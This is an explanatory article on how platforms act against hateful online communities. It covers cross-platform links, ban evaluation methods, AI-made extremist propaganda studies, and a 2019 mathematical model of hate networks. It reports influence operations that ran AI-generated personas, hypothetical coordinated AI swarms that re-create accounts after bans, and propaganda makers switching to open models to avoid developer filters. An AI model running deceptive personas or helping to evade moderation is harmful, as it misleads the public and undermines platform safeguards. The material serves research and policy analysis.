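# Network-level action against AI-amplified harmful communities across platforms

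## Harmful online communities, how platforms act on them, and what generative AI adds

A harmful online community is a group, page, channel or forum that promotes hate, extremism or abuse. Examples range from a neo-Nazi channel on the messaging app Telegram to a subreddit (a themed forum on Reddit) whose members harass strangers. Platforms respond by deleting posts, suspending accounts or closing the community. The people involved often regroup somewhere else, and much of the dispute over these measures is about how much they lose by moving. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, adds to the difficulty because one person can now use it to write the posts of a whole community and run accounts that pass for its members.

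### Communities and the links between them

In *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content*, Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues (2021) counted a community as hateful if 2 of its 20 most recent posts called for or practised hatred or violence against people because of their race, religion, gender, immigration status or a similar trait. This threshold is low, since nine in ten posts may be harmless, but it includes communities that post their worst material infrequently. They found 1,245 hateful communities on six platforms: Facebook, Instagram, the Russian network VKontakte, Telegram, the lightly moderated network Gab and the anonymous message board 4chan. These communities published 29.77 million posts between June 2019 and March 2020, so the data show human activity before generative AI was common.

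Communities connect in two ways. Members of one post a hyperlink that takes readers into another, or the same people belong to both and carry material back and forth. A cluster is a set of communities that links or shared members join together, often across several platforms. (Velásquez and colleagues use the word for a single community, as do the researchers who mapped hate groups in the journal *Nature* in 2019.)

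Links let users get around barriers that one platform puts up alone. Facebook automatically blocked posts that linked to 4chan, but users could still link to a VKontakte group, which could link to 4chan. Links from VKontakte to Telegram made up 40.83% of the cross-platform links that Velásquez and colleagues counted. They also describe how groups use such links to recruit. A group keeps a page on a large platform, shares provocative news and memes there without quite breaking the rules, and then steers the followers it trusts to Telegram or Gab, where members talk more openly.

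Most of the hateful communities were outside the network's largest connected piece, which contained 341 of them, or 27.4%. A link also doesn't show how many people, if any, followed it. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025), which maps about 30 platforms, labels any ordinary community that a hateful one linked to as "vulnerable mainstream" because it is one click from hate, so the label marks only a possible route.

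Shared members are harder to trace than links, because few people announce that they are the same person on two sites. Some of Reddit's bans led to a rare exception. Many users moved to Voat, a similar site, where they re-created the banned communities and kept their old usernames, so they can be traced across both sites in the dataset from *The Big Ban Theory* (2026).

This helps explain why a closed community reappears. Closing it deletes a page, but the members still know one another, often from a second community that the platform has not touched, and somebody can post the replacement's address there. How well they regroup seems to depend on what held them together. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), a study of four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020, loosely organised communities scattered into Voat's general forums, while ideologically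 cohesive ones gathered again in forums of their own.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also saw terrorist groups try to return to its services in 2024 and early 2025, partly because other platforms had changed their enforcement and pushed propaganda networks out. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), members kept their command channels on messaging services and sent followers from there to new Facebook and Instagram accounts.

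### The levels at which a platform can act

A platform has six levels to choose from, and they differ in how many people each decision touches.

- A post. A moderator deletes one message and leaves its author's account alone.
- An account. A platform bans one influencer for breaking its rules on hate speech.
- A community. Reddit closes a subreddit, and everyone in it loses the forum, including members who broke no rule.
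- A linked set. Meta removed about 1,100 accounts, pages and other items that belonged to one terrorist organisation in December 2024, then about 4,300 more in a two-week effort the following February. Meta describes the approach as taking a network down "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal".
- A whole site. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, on 11 January 2021, a case that Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) examined in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*.
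- Several platforms at once. Companies in Lantern, a child-safety programme, pass one another signals about accounts and web addresses, as Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains. Each company then investigates on its own service, which falls short of removing the same cluster everywhere on the same day.

Individual-targeted action means removing or limiting accounts one by one, based on what each has done. Cluster-targeted action means acting at one time on a whole community, a linked set of communities, or the core members who hold them together. Deplatforming is the permanent removal of an account, a community or a site from a service it depends on. Because the word covers all three levels, findings about deplatforming influencers may not apply to deplatforming a website.

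Platforms can also contain harmful communities by breaking the links between them instead of removing them. Velásquez and colleagues propose that two platforms estimate how many indirect routes run between them, and that each then concentrate its moderators on material passing through. Spreaders then face a higher risk of detection on the short routes and have to take longer ones, which delays them. This is a prediction from a mathematical model, as are the effects of the four policies that the 2019 *Nature* team proposed.

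### What an evaluation has to measure

Activity inside a closed community necessarily falls to zero, so that drop does not show that the closure worked. A good evaluation measures what former members do on the rest of the original platform and elsewhere, how the people who stay behave, and how much harmful material people view as well as post.

Activity elsewhere is the hardest of these to measure, because platforms rarely see one another's data. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly looked at one platform, or at a pair in which the second site existed as a substitute for the first. Those studies missed members who left for Telegram. Indirect measures can also mislead. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) compared responses on Voat and found that activity at the destination, talk about migrating and wider discussion of the platform's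 decisions can diverge. It recommends analysing each separately. Its method tracked talk and did not match accounts, so it cannot show who moved.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarize earlier work as finding less harm overall after deplatforming, but more harmful behaviour among users who stayed active. Part of that pattern could come from a change in who is included in the average. If a community has 100 members, of whom 80 write one hateful post a week and 20 write ten, the average is 2.8. If a ban makes the 80 quit and changes nothing about the other 20, the average rises to 10 while the weekly total falls from 280 posts to 200, even though nobody has become more extreme. Researchers can detect a real backlash, meaning a rise in harmful activity among those closest to whatever the platform removed, only by following the same people before and after.

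The average effect of an intervention can hide large differences between users. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which many users responded very differently from what was typical of their community. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) uses similar evidence to conclude that no single action works equally well across users, outcomes and settings.

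Most studies count posts and comments because those are public, so they miss the many people who only read. To include these readers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Nielsen panels of 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States, who agreed to have tracking software on their devices in return for payment. The software records visits even when the visitor writes nothing. The panels probably underrepresent committed extremists, who seem unlikely to sign up for tracking.

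### Difference-in-differences

Suppose hateful posting falls after a ban. It might have fallen anyway. Difference-in-differences is a method that deals with this by comparing the change in a group that the intervention hit (the treated group) with the change in a similar group that it did not (the control group):

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

In a hypothetical case, a platform closes forum A in March and leaves a similar forum, B, open. Researchers count the hateful posts that the average member of each forum writes per month, on that platform and on every other site they can observe.

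| Hateful posts per member per month | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A, same platform | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Members of B, same platform | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| Members of A, other sites | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| Members of B, other sites | 2 | 4 | +2 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall of 8 posts per person per month to the ban. But B's members also posted 3 fewer, perhaps because an election had passed, so the estimate for the original platform is −8 − (−3) = −5. The estimate for other sites is 7 − 2 = +5. The ban therefore shifted five posts per person per month to other sites and eliminated none. A researcher with data from only the original platform would have concluded that the ban reduced posting.

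The method assumes that, without the ban, A's members would have changed by as much as B's members did. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups changed in parallel before the ban, match people on age, sex and earlier activity, and run placebo tests, which repeat the analysis for a time when no intervention happened and should find no effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Parler's visitors with matched visitors to other fringe sites and found that the earlier trends were parallel.

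Community bans can violate the assumption in two ways. First, platforms often act in the middle of a scandal, when activity is at a peak and would have dropped anyway. Second, displaced members may move into the control group. If A's banned members join B and make its regulars more hateful, the ban itself raises B's numbers, and the calculation overstates the ban's benefit. Such migration can be large. According to the 2025 study of Reddit's ban waves, so many newcomers arrived on Voat between 2015 and 2018 that they formed their own social structures and bypassed the existing core of general forums.

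### Three hypotheses about generative AI

Most field evidence on bans concerns real people who had to write their own posts. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write text and can run accounts, may change that in three ways. These are hypotheses, and the early evidence comes mainly from company reports on fraud and on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts hide who runs them and work together to mislead others. These reports have no control groups and cover only the networks that the companies caught.

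The hypothesis about how communities form is that AI makes them easier to start, because a founder no longer needs human contributors. AI personas, which are accounts with a consistent invented identity and posts written by an AI model, can supply both the content and the apparent members. The policy article *AI-driven disinformation* reports that in July 2024 US authorities exposed nearly 1,000 such accounts on X that Russian intelligence services ran with one software tool. The accounts had generated portraits and backstories. Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. One operation based in Israel used clusters of automated accounts to write relevant comments under its main accounts, which its operators called "Mother-Child".

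A community's apparent members may not be real people. About 248,000 accounts followed the Israeli operation's Instagram profiles, though some of those accounts may also be fake. A Russian network with far more elaborate personas, including matching videos and a fictitious think tank, had about 200 followers on Instagram and about 200 on Facebook. Studies therefore need to test whether AI-made activity attracts real people.

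A community whose content comes from a model may rebuild faster after a removal. Earlier research reviewed in *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (2025) suggests that a few active users have disproportionate influence in hate communities. If software can replace those users, removing them should do less damage to the community. Quick rebuilding is already common. TikTok (2024) removed over 70,000 accounts for covert influence that year, and tens of thousands of them were attempts to return. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes somebody was storing for later use. However, neither company attributes these accounts to AI, and account farms existed before LLMs. A fair test would compare how long AI-run and human-run communities take to return after removal.

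Defenders can use generative AI too. Meta uses an LLM to find accounts that a terrorist organisation in Colombia keeps re-creating, and a person makes the final decision. Meta also maintains that it can still detect AI-run networks by their behaviour, because well-written text does not hide how accounts operate. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it adds that it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous AI agents extensively.

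Migration, the move of members or activity to another platform after an intervention, may change the most with generative AI. When a human community moves, each member has to hear about the new place, open an account and choose to go, and some people drop out at each step. Much of the case for bans rests on that loss. An AI persona avoids it because its operator can load the same name, portrait and writing style into a new account on any service. An AI swarm, many personas that share a goal and coordinate with little human direction, could in principle do so on several services at once. Human readers still have to follow, so if this hypothesis is right, posts should reappear after a ban much faster than viewers do. Only an evaluation of both posting and passive viewing would reveal that gap.

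### Whether the rules on AI act on items or on networks

Platforms' current rules on AI-generated content act on single items and on the accounts that post them. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Twenty-five platforms applied their existing content rules to AI material, which was the most common approach, and 18 had rules or systems for disclosing or labelling it. Fewer restricted what users could post or earn money from, controlled the output of their own AI tools, or gave users ways to recognise and filter AI content. Platforms penalised violations by removing the item, adding a warning label or limiting the account.

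None of these approaches treats a group of coordinated accounts as a unit. Labelling fits particularly poorly because disclosure rules on the largest platforms mostly cover realistic images, audio and video, and an AI persona's posts are often plain text.

Platforms have separate rules on networks, but these don't mention AI. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta removes the fake accounts, Pages and Groups in a deceptive network whatever they post, and may leave up genuine communities that the operators had infiltrated. TikTok also looks at behaviour and technical links between accounts. Both companies' rules target deception, so they cover networks of invented people but not a hateful community whose real members post AI-made propaganda under their own names. Meta can still disable whole networks under its separate policy on dangerous organisations, which covers terrorist groups.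 It is much less clear how far that policy applies to a loose set of hateful pages with no organisation behind them.

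## AI-made propaganda among Islamic State supporters and the far right

Loose circles of supporters now make some of their own propaganda with generative AI. These circles fall between the platforms' rules on deceptive networks and their rules on terrorist organisations. Several groups of researchers monitored this propaganda in 2025 and 2026. They all searched social media for real extremist posts and described what they found, without a comparison group.

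### Jihadist videos on TikTok

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism, spent six months following accounts that use generative AI to make crude videos praising jihadist violence. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) counts 150 such videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, or about 36,000 per video. Views varied widely. Two videos by the same maker drew 3,970 and 34,500 views, and a third, by someone else, drew 187,000.

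The researchers searched for the names of attackers and ideologues and for related hashtags, which they had picked up from TikTok's recommendations. They watched videos but did not like, follow or comment. After they had viewed five of these videos, TikTok began recommending similar ones, although ISD did not set out to test the recommendation system. The same searches on Instagram and Facebook found little. Because the method depended on keywords, 150 is a minimum. ISD did not count jihadist videos made without AI, so the study's data do not show what share of all jihadist videos were made with AI.

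ISD sorts the makers into three types. Some support Islamic State or al-Qaeda and remake the groups' official output in popular formats. Others are fans of mass killers and celebrate attacks on Christians, partly as revenge for attacks on Muslims. The rest are trolls who want attention and have no firm ideology. ISD says the fans drive much of the production, but it does not report how many of the 71 accounts belonged to each type.

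All of them borrow from ordinary internet trends. Commercial AI apps offer templates that place a person in a football crowd or make a figure dance, and propaganda makers put well-known attackers into these templates. They also use filters to turn official propaganda into cartoons, which seemed to get past moderation, though ISD could not establish why. One account posted 25 of these cartoons between June and August 2026 and collected more than 137,000 views.

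On 2 September, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active. By 8 September, when ISD published, all of them had been removed. The study stops there, so it cannot show whether the makers returned under other names.

### The far right and antisemitic posts

*The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by the German deradicalisation organisation Violence Prevention Network, looks at fewer accounts and includes no systematic count. It covers the second quarter of 2026 and describes three Instagram accounts in detail, all posting images that the monitoring team presumes to be AI-made. A far-right account with 24,000 followers idealises white families and promotes the removal of migrants. An Islamist account with just over 1,600 followers publishes long animated videos about resistance to the German state. A conspiracy account with more than 410,000 followers uses AI for diagrams that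 make its claims look scientific.

The largest count is in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online. It is based on 307 public posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, dated between January 2025 and February 2026, which drew 30.3 million views. CyberWell found candidates with keyword searches and AI detection tools. Analysts then checked each post, using platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws and what users said about it to judge whether AI had made it. Nearly all the posts are in English.

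Platforms had removed 63.5% of them by the time of the analysis. The counts below follow from CyberWell's percentages.

| Platform | AI-made posts | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

CyberWell's 2025 review of antisemitic posts of every kind found a lower removal rate, 52.5%. Most of the gap reflects the share of posts from X, which removes little, so it does not show that platforms are stricter with AI-made material. X supplied 37% of the posts in that review and 8.1% of the AI-made posts. Without X, the removal rates are roughly 67% for AI-made posts and 66% for antisemitic posts in general. The mix of content also affects the rate, because platforms removed 87.3% of the AI-made posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called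 for violence, but only about half of the rest, which relied on stereotypes, mockery or coded jokes. CyberWell's own reports may also explain some of the removals, since Meta, TikTok and YouTube give them special attention under its status as a trusted flagger.

Late removal is another problem. Violent posts often stayed up long enough to get hundreds of thousands of views, and a few got millions. Even if a platform has removed most of these posts by the end of the year, many people may already have seen them.

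Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compared AI use by four kinds of threat actor: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels (men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners) and other violent misogynists, and nihilistic networks that celebrate violence for its own sake. They summarise their findings on images and video in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), an article for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. Their account is qualitative and describes how uses differ between movements, with little information on how common each use is.

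The jihadist material they describe differs from what ISD found. It mostly avoids gore, which might trigger moderation, and human faces, which strict Salafi teaching forbids depicting. It prefers symbols such as lions and horsemen, and it sometimes hides propaganda inside harmless-looking pictures. The TikTok videos ISD found center on the faces of attackers, probably because ISD's sample included fans and trolls who don't care about religious rules. Extreme-right makers put their own attackers into the same scenes that ISD found, dancing or watching sport, so a single consumer template can serve movements that regard each other as enemies.

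### What researchers have documented and what they infer

Extremists' documented uses of AI are fairly modest. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, lists translating manifestos, making propaganda images and disguising material to avoid detection, and describes most uses as still exploratory. Researchers have also documented new visual styles and new kinds of propagandists, including people with no loyalty to the group whose violence they celebrate. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, argues that cybercriminals, rather than extremists, drive the most sophisticated harms.

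It is less certain that extremists now produce more propaganda in total. CyberWell's data come closest to showing a trend, since 98.4% of the posts date from June 2025 or later, and the war between Israel and Iran that June coincided with a wave of AI-made songs and videos. But this is a rise in the posts CyberWell found and kept, which may not reflect a rise in total output. CyberWell also reports that its AI-made posts are more than twice as likely to call for or justify violence as posts in its general 2025 collection. One AI-made song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv accounts for a significant share of the AI-made posts, so it may explain part of that gap.

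The Violence Prevention Network's monitoring team says that AI images make it easier for extremists to look like a significant movement. Iman Atta, the director of Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim incidents in Britain, told Eastern Eye much the same about small networks, and said that actors based in Russia were behind the trend. People are plausibly more willing to join a movement that looks large, but neither organisation tested this.

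None of these sources measures a change in how many extremist communities form or how large they become. ISD counts accounts, videos and views. The Violence Prevention Network gives follower numbers at one moment, and CyberWell gives views and interactions. One person who watches 40 videos adds 40 views and may join nothing. The three Instagram accounts don't suggest a simple link either: the one that relies most heavily on AI has the fewest followers. (Three accounts are far too few to settle it.)

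There is little direct evidence about communities, but ISD observed that the three types of maker mix. Supporters of Islamic State replied to fans of mass killers in the comments, and both reshared the trolls' videos. AI-made videos may be giving separate circles something in common, but the mixing began before generative video was easy to make, so AI seems to have given an existing scene a new way to make things. ISD dates the change to 2020 and 2021, when young jihadist supporters started to copy the memes and slang of the extreme right. *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, also reports that by 2021 minors were becoming the backbone of this subculture.

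Weaker moderation could also explain whatever growth there has been. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* attributes the Islamic State's online success to platforms cutting back their moderation, which would help propaganda of any kind. A difference-in-differences study could separate the two causes by comparing membership changes in communities that adopted AI with those in similar communities on the same platform that did not. Telegram displays subscriber numbers for its channels, so the comparison looks feasible there. Millar (2026) says in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* that significant work remains to understand how extremists exploit AI.

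### Propaganda without a media office

In a centralised movement, a media office films, edits, translates and approves the material, and supporters pass it on. Arresting staff or closing official channels therefore reduces the supply for everyone. Islamic State moved away from this arrangement well before generative AI. When important official outlets went silent as the group lost territory in Iraq and Syria, unofficial outlets run by supporters kept supplying propaganda. ISD's census lists more than 107 of them, some partly defunct, and new ones appear weekly. Most still imitated the official style, which took some skill and deference to the group.

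Generative AI lets a teenager with a phone produce a propaganda video in minutes from a commercial template, without an editor, a translator or anybody's approval. Jihadist groups have tried to control how supporters use it. According to ISD's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda — and plan attacks* (2026), Islamic State media published guidelines on using AI, and some jihadist groups have called its use an obligation while asking supporters to be responsible. ISD found that younger supporters ignored this guidance entirely.

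Removing a leader whose instructions these makers already ignore would probably change little about what they post. It might still affect the committed supporters, who rework official bulletins and footage and so depend on the group for new material, although they also have years of old propaganda to use. By contrast, one of the best-known interventions, Facebook's removal of the core members of hate organisations, relied on each organisation having a core.

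Action against an organisation may have little effect on its audience, as a German case shows. In November 2025 the interior ministry banned Muslim Interaktiv, an Islamist group. The Violence Prevention Network reports that many of the groups active online then renamed their official channels, deleted their old posts and continued under personal names. They kept their followers, and did not need AI to do so. New profiles also appeared, including the account that publishes the animated videos.

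The far-right account with 24,000 followers is evidence to the contrary. The monitoring team believes that its images come from an activist in the Identitarian Movement, a far-right network, who also runs a media company. A shop sells the images as stickers. If the team is right, AI has lowered a professional producer's costs, and there is still a producer to act against.

A single person without an organisation can also draw a large share of the views. One Instagram user published about 17 of CyberWell's 307 posts, which drew some 5.6 million views, or 18.6% of the total. Removing that account early would have prevented more views than removing dozens of average accounts. The song about Tel Aviv also came from one creator, but other people uploaded it to all the major platforms. Banning the creator would not have removed those copies, so platforms had to find each one, and CyberWell asked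 them to remove the song at scale.

Acting on the whole community is also difficult, because on TikTok there is often no group to close. Hashtags, reshares and recommendations connect the accounts that ISD followed, and a viewer can take part without joining anything. Cluster-targeted action here would mean identifying all the linked accounts and removing them together. Containment would mean changing the recommendation system so that it doesn't lead viewers from one account to the next. Nobody has tested either approach on this material. On prosecution, the researcher who described the youth scene in 2021 warned that a challenge spread over so many platforms "would simply exhaust resources".

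Propaganda makers now depend on a few consumer AI apps and models, several of which ISD and CyberWell name. When a developer blocks a particular use, it affects every maker on its service at once, whichever platform they post to. But makers can switch to open models, which anyone can run and modify without the developer's filters.

### Recommendations and objections

ISD's study makes no recommendations. CyberWell wants platforms to state that their rules on hate and violence apply equally to AI-made posts, detect coded material better, and stop accepting disclaimers such as a satire hashtag as an excuse. It asks AI companies to name the groups their safety rules protect and asks lawmakers to improve transparency and coordination between platforms.

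CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta remove more because their rules on AI content are more explicit. The comparison with X only weakly supports this, because X removed only about 29% of antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025, so its problem seems to be enforcement in general. Ignoring disclaimers also risks removing genuine satire. CyberWell's classification of posts is disputed too. It uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, plus two categories of its own, and critics of that definition say it can catch harsh criticism of Israel.

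In the second part of their article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) object to generic safeguards. Many existing thresholds depend on obvious names and slogans, weapons, attack planning or direct incitement, and much AI-made extremist material contains none of these. A filter is likely to miss a cartoon of a dancing attacker unless it has been trained to recognise the person. They want developers to test models against the habits of each kind of threat actor, with help from subject experts, and to publish the results. They also want AI labs and social media platforms to routinely share warning signals and let outside researchers contribute.

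One objection is that the categories are becoming less distinct. The makers ISD studied copy one another across ideological lines, and Neves describes an eroding boundary between cybercriminals and extremists. This suggests that testers should also watch for techniques that pass from one group to another. Macdonald and Czerwinsky allow for some of this by including "hybridised threats" in their fourth category. Privacy is another concern, and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to increase the risks of surveillance as it strengthens counterterrorism tools. Sharing signals about teenagers who reshare a tasteless video raises many more difficulties than sharing signals about a known terrorist channel, and the two appear close together in ISD's sample.

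## The 2019 map of hate groups on Facebook and VKontakte

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, argues that platforms miss the groups people join because they tend to fight online hate by looking for individual offenders or banning a whole ideology. *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* (Johnson, Leahy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) maps extreme-right groups on Facebook and VKontakte, models how they pass material around, and proposes four policies. The paper uses "cluster" for a single group or page. The map shows human activity, mostly from 2018, before generative AI was widespread. The researchers simulated the policies but did not try any of them on a platform.

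### How they built the map

The researchers started with one hateful community and looked for others that had exchanged an explicit link with it. They repeated this from each new community every day until the search led only to communities already on their list. Software they wrote agreed with their manual search about 90% of the time. They used only public data, and they left out Twitter because its users follow one another openly and don't gather in closed groups where nobody disagrees with them.

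| | Facebook | VKontakte | Between the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 26 | 742 | – | 768 |
| Links | 64 | 502 | 12 | 578 |

The researchers estimate that roughly a million people belonged to these communities. They describe a highly interconnected network with "hate highways" running across platforms, countries and languages. The counts support a weaker claim, because joining 768 communities into one network takes at least 767 links. The map has 578, so it must fall into at least 190 separate pieces. Nearly 97% of the communities are on VKontakte, and only 12 links cross between the platforms. However, the map leaves out some connections, such as people who belong to groups on both sites and routes through a third platform. In 2021, Velásquez and colleagues, including Johnson, extended the search to six platforms and examined more than 12,100 links.

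The researchers also assumed that the members were people. An earlier draft, *Social media cluster dynamics create resilient global hate highways* (2018), argued that frequent interaction between members exposes bots, which administrators then remove. That argument is weaker today because AI personas can now hold conversations.

### Three ways across

Johnson and colleagues saw communities cross between Facebook and VKontakte in three ways. In mirroring, a community keeps a matching version of itself on each platform. Direct links take readers from a community on one platform to a different community on the other. In reincarnation, a banned community returns in altered form to the platform that banned it.

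The paper's example of reincarnation is the Ku Klux Klan. Facebook had banned Klan groups, but nearly 60 survived on VKontakte, some with posts in Ukrainian. Then the Ukrainian government banned VKontakte, and the Klan reappeared on Facebook with thousands of supporters and "KuKluxKlan" written in Cyrillic letters. Facebook's ban was still in force, but detection software built for English was less likely to recognise the name.

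This is one unusual case. The supporters came back because a government had blocked the platform they had moved to, so it is weak evidence of how often banned groups return when that platform stays open. Their reason for the spelling is also uncertain. Johnson called it a disguise in a 2019 GW Hatchet article, *Research team sets recommendations for removing online hate groups*, but Ukrainian speakers write in Cyrillic anyway.

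The paper's evidence that hate networks repair themselves "when attacked" has a similar gap. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, news reports discussed the suspect's interest in the Klan. Over the following days, VKontakte users joined more Klan groups, which strongly linked the largest ones through shared members. Jihadist groups drew together similarly in March 2015, amid rumours that an air strike had wounded the leader of Islamic State. Both episodes show supporters uniting under outside pressure, but no platform had removed anything in either case, so they are weak evidence of what happens after a ban.

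### The ring model

The paper's most surprising claim, based on a mathematical model, is that a platform can make things worse elsewhere by closing links to its own site.

Suppose that 100 communities on VKontakte form a ring, and each passes material only to the next. A post must then travel halfway round the ring on average, or about 50 steps, to get from one community to another.

Each community also has a probability *q* of sending its material through Facebook, so the ring has about *ρ* = *cq* links to Facebook. A post can now move along the ring to the nearest community with a link, hop through Facebook, and come back to VKontakte close to its destination. The hop adds a penalty, *R*, for the risk that Facebook's moderators notice and punish the people involved. The model measures *R* in steps, so a riskier hop counts as a longer one. Johnson and colleagues assume that *R* rises in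 proportion to the number of links, *R* = *kρ*, because more links attract more attention.

For a large ring, their formula for the route through Facebook reduces to approximately:

average route ≈ 2*c*/*ρ* + *kρ* − 1

The first term is the distance along the ring to a linked community at one end and from a linked community at the other, and it shrinks as links are added. The second term is the risk, which grows with the number of links. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *ρ* = √(2*c*/*k*). Above that number of links, closing some reduces the risk of using the rest by more than it lengthens the walk.

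The table uses the full formula to show how large the effect can be, assuming a ring of 100 communities in which each link counts as one step.

| Links to Facebook | Average steps between two VKontakte communities |
|---|---|
| 60 | 43.0 |
| 40 | 34.4 |
| 13 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 |

If Facebook cuts the links from 60 to 13, it nearly halves the distance between hateful communities on VKontakte, where material then spreads faster. The communities are still closer together with 5 links than with 60, so in this example Facebook has to close nearly all the links to make the paths longer than they were at the start.

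Most of this depends on the assumption about risk. The model treats a crossing as safer when fewer links remain, as if moderators watched less closely once traffic fell. If Facebook kept the risk of each crossing constant, closing links would always lengthen the paths. The containment proposal by Velásquez and colleagues uses this by having platforms set the risk deliberately.

It is also unclear whether real networks are on the harmful side of the curve, where closing links shortens paths. The whole map had 12 links between the platforms. Even if all 12 belonged to a single ring of 100 communities, closing some would shorten paths only if each link added the equivalent of more than about one step. The researchers did not estimate that figure from data. They report that rings of connected communities were fairly common.

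With many platforms, the model predicts "dark pools", parts of the less policed platforms where hateful communities connect mainly with one another. According to the 2018 draft, these can form abruptly even when moderators tighten their policing gradually, because the shortest routes switch to avoid the strict platform. The communities keep their old outside links but stop using them, so a moderator watching from another platform would see little activity. The draft proposes that platforms coordinate how much risk each imposes.

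### The four policies

Johnson and colleagues propose two policies that a platform would impose directly and two that it would start among its users. They claim that all platforms could adopt them at the same time without sharing sensitive data. They simulated the policies' effects on invented populations of 1,000 to 10,000 people and describe the analysis as "highly idealized".

**Banning smaller communities first** would keep new large ones from forming, because in the model large communities form when smaller ones merge. A platform that removes the largest will soon face others of similar size. Community sizes roughly follow a power law, with very many small communities and a few huge ones, and the small ones are also easier to find. Johnson also told The GW Hatchet that leaders of large groups have the means to sue.

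Casey Newton, in *Researchers propose a new approach for dismantling online hate networks*, a column for The Verge, found starting with small groups the most persuasive of the four proposals but asked how a platform could justify leaving the large groups up in the meantime. The Klan data also cast doubt on it. The 50 to 60 Klan communities on VKontakte had around 10,000 followers between them, and the largest community alone had just over 10,000. Nearly every follower must have belonged to it, so closing that one community would have affected almost all of them, while closing dozens of tiny ones would have affected few. The case for starting small depends on how fast a replacement grows, and the paper takes that rate from its model.

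Banning a small random share of users spreads the bans thinly, so no community loses enough members at once to have a reason to rally. It also reduces the risk of lawsuits and, Johnson told The GW Hatchet, avoids turning leaders into martyrs. In Scientific American's *Researchers Model Online Hate Networks in Effort to Battle Them*, Johnson said randomly banning 10% of individuals could shrink the global hate network by as much as 50%.

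The simulations removed 10%, 30% or 50% of users. Removing even 10% of the million people on the map would mean 100,000 bans. Newton objects that platforms try to write clear rules and apply them to everyone, and that random bans would be unfair by design. Two members with identical records could get different treatment. The model also depends on banned users staying away, or at least not returning quickly under new names.

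The researchers saw a reasonable number of active anti-hate users in their data. A platform could help these users form groups to debate the hateful communities, for instance by running artificial anti-hate accounts as a starting point. In the simulation, the time until the hateful population dies out depends on how many people each side starts with and how quickly the platform bans people.

Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that can lead to violence, asked in Scientific American how the neutralising would work. Her research suggests that showing anti-hate material to hateful accounts can deepen their commitment. Other evidence is more favourable. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) found that counter-speech may help curb hateful talk, especially when people organise it, though the researchers make no causal claim. *No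 Love Among Haters* (2023) used causal methods and found that negative interactions reduce engagement in hateful communities. Its sample was much larger than those in earlier work, which had covered two to four communities. Members who post less in one community may still hold the same views or post somewhere else.

The artificial accounts are a problem in themselves because platforms such as Meta would be running the kind of account that their own rules ban. Language models now make such accounts cheap to run, but that doesn't resolve the conflict with the rules.

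The researchers suggest setting rival hate groups against each other. Some white supremacists, for example, want a united Europe under a Hitler-like regime, while others oppose a united Europe. They propose adding a third population of users to bring out such differences until members lose interest. Newton objects that a platform would have to host the argument, even though its rules require it to remove hate speech as soon as it finds any.

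The simulation is also a poor match for the idea, because it does not model two hateful communities quarrelling with each other. It adds 100 "peacekeepers", divided into groups of various sizes, to a contest between hateful and anti-hate communities, and measures how long the hateful ones last. A quarrel between two hateful communities could as easily produce more extreme posts, as each side tries to outdo the other.

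### Reactions to the proposals

Science's *‘Dark pools’ of hate flourish online* (2019) called the four policies controversial. Noemi Derzsy summarised them sympathetically in a Nature commentary, *Strategies for combating online hate* (2019). The Next Web's *Researchers propose aggressive new method to eradicate online hate groups* (2019) quotes Derzsy's further point that platforms should choose between them only on the basis of empirical analysis and close monitoring of the groups. Benesch had doubts about the artificial accounts but praised the paper for examining what deletion does, since people too often assume that it works.

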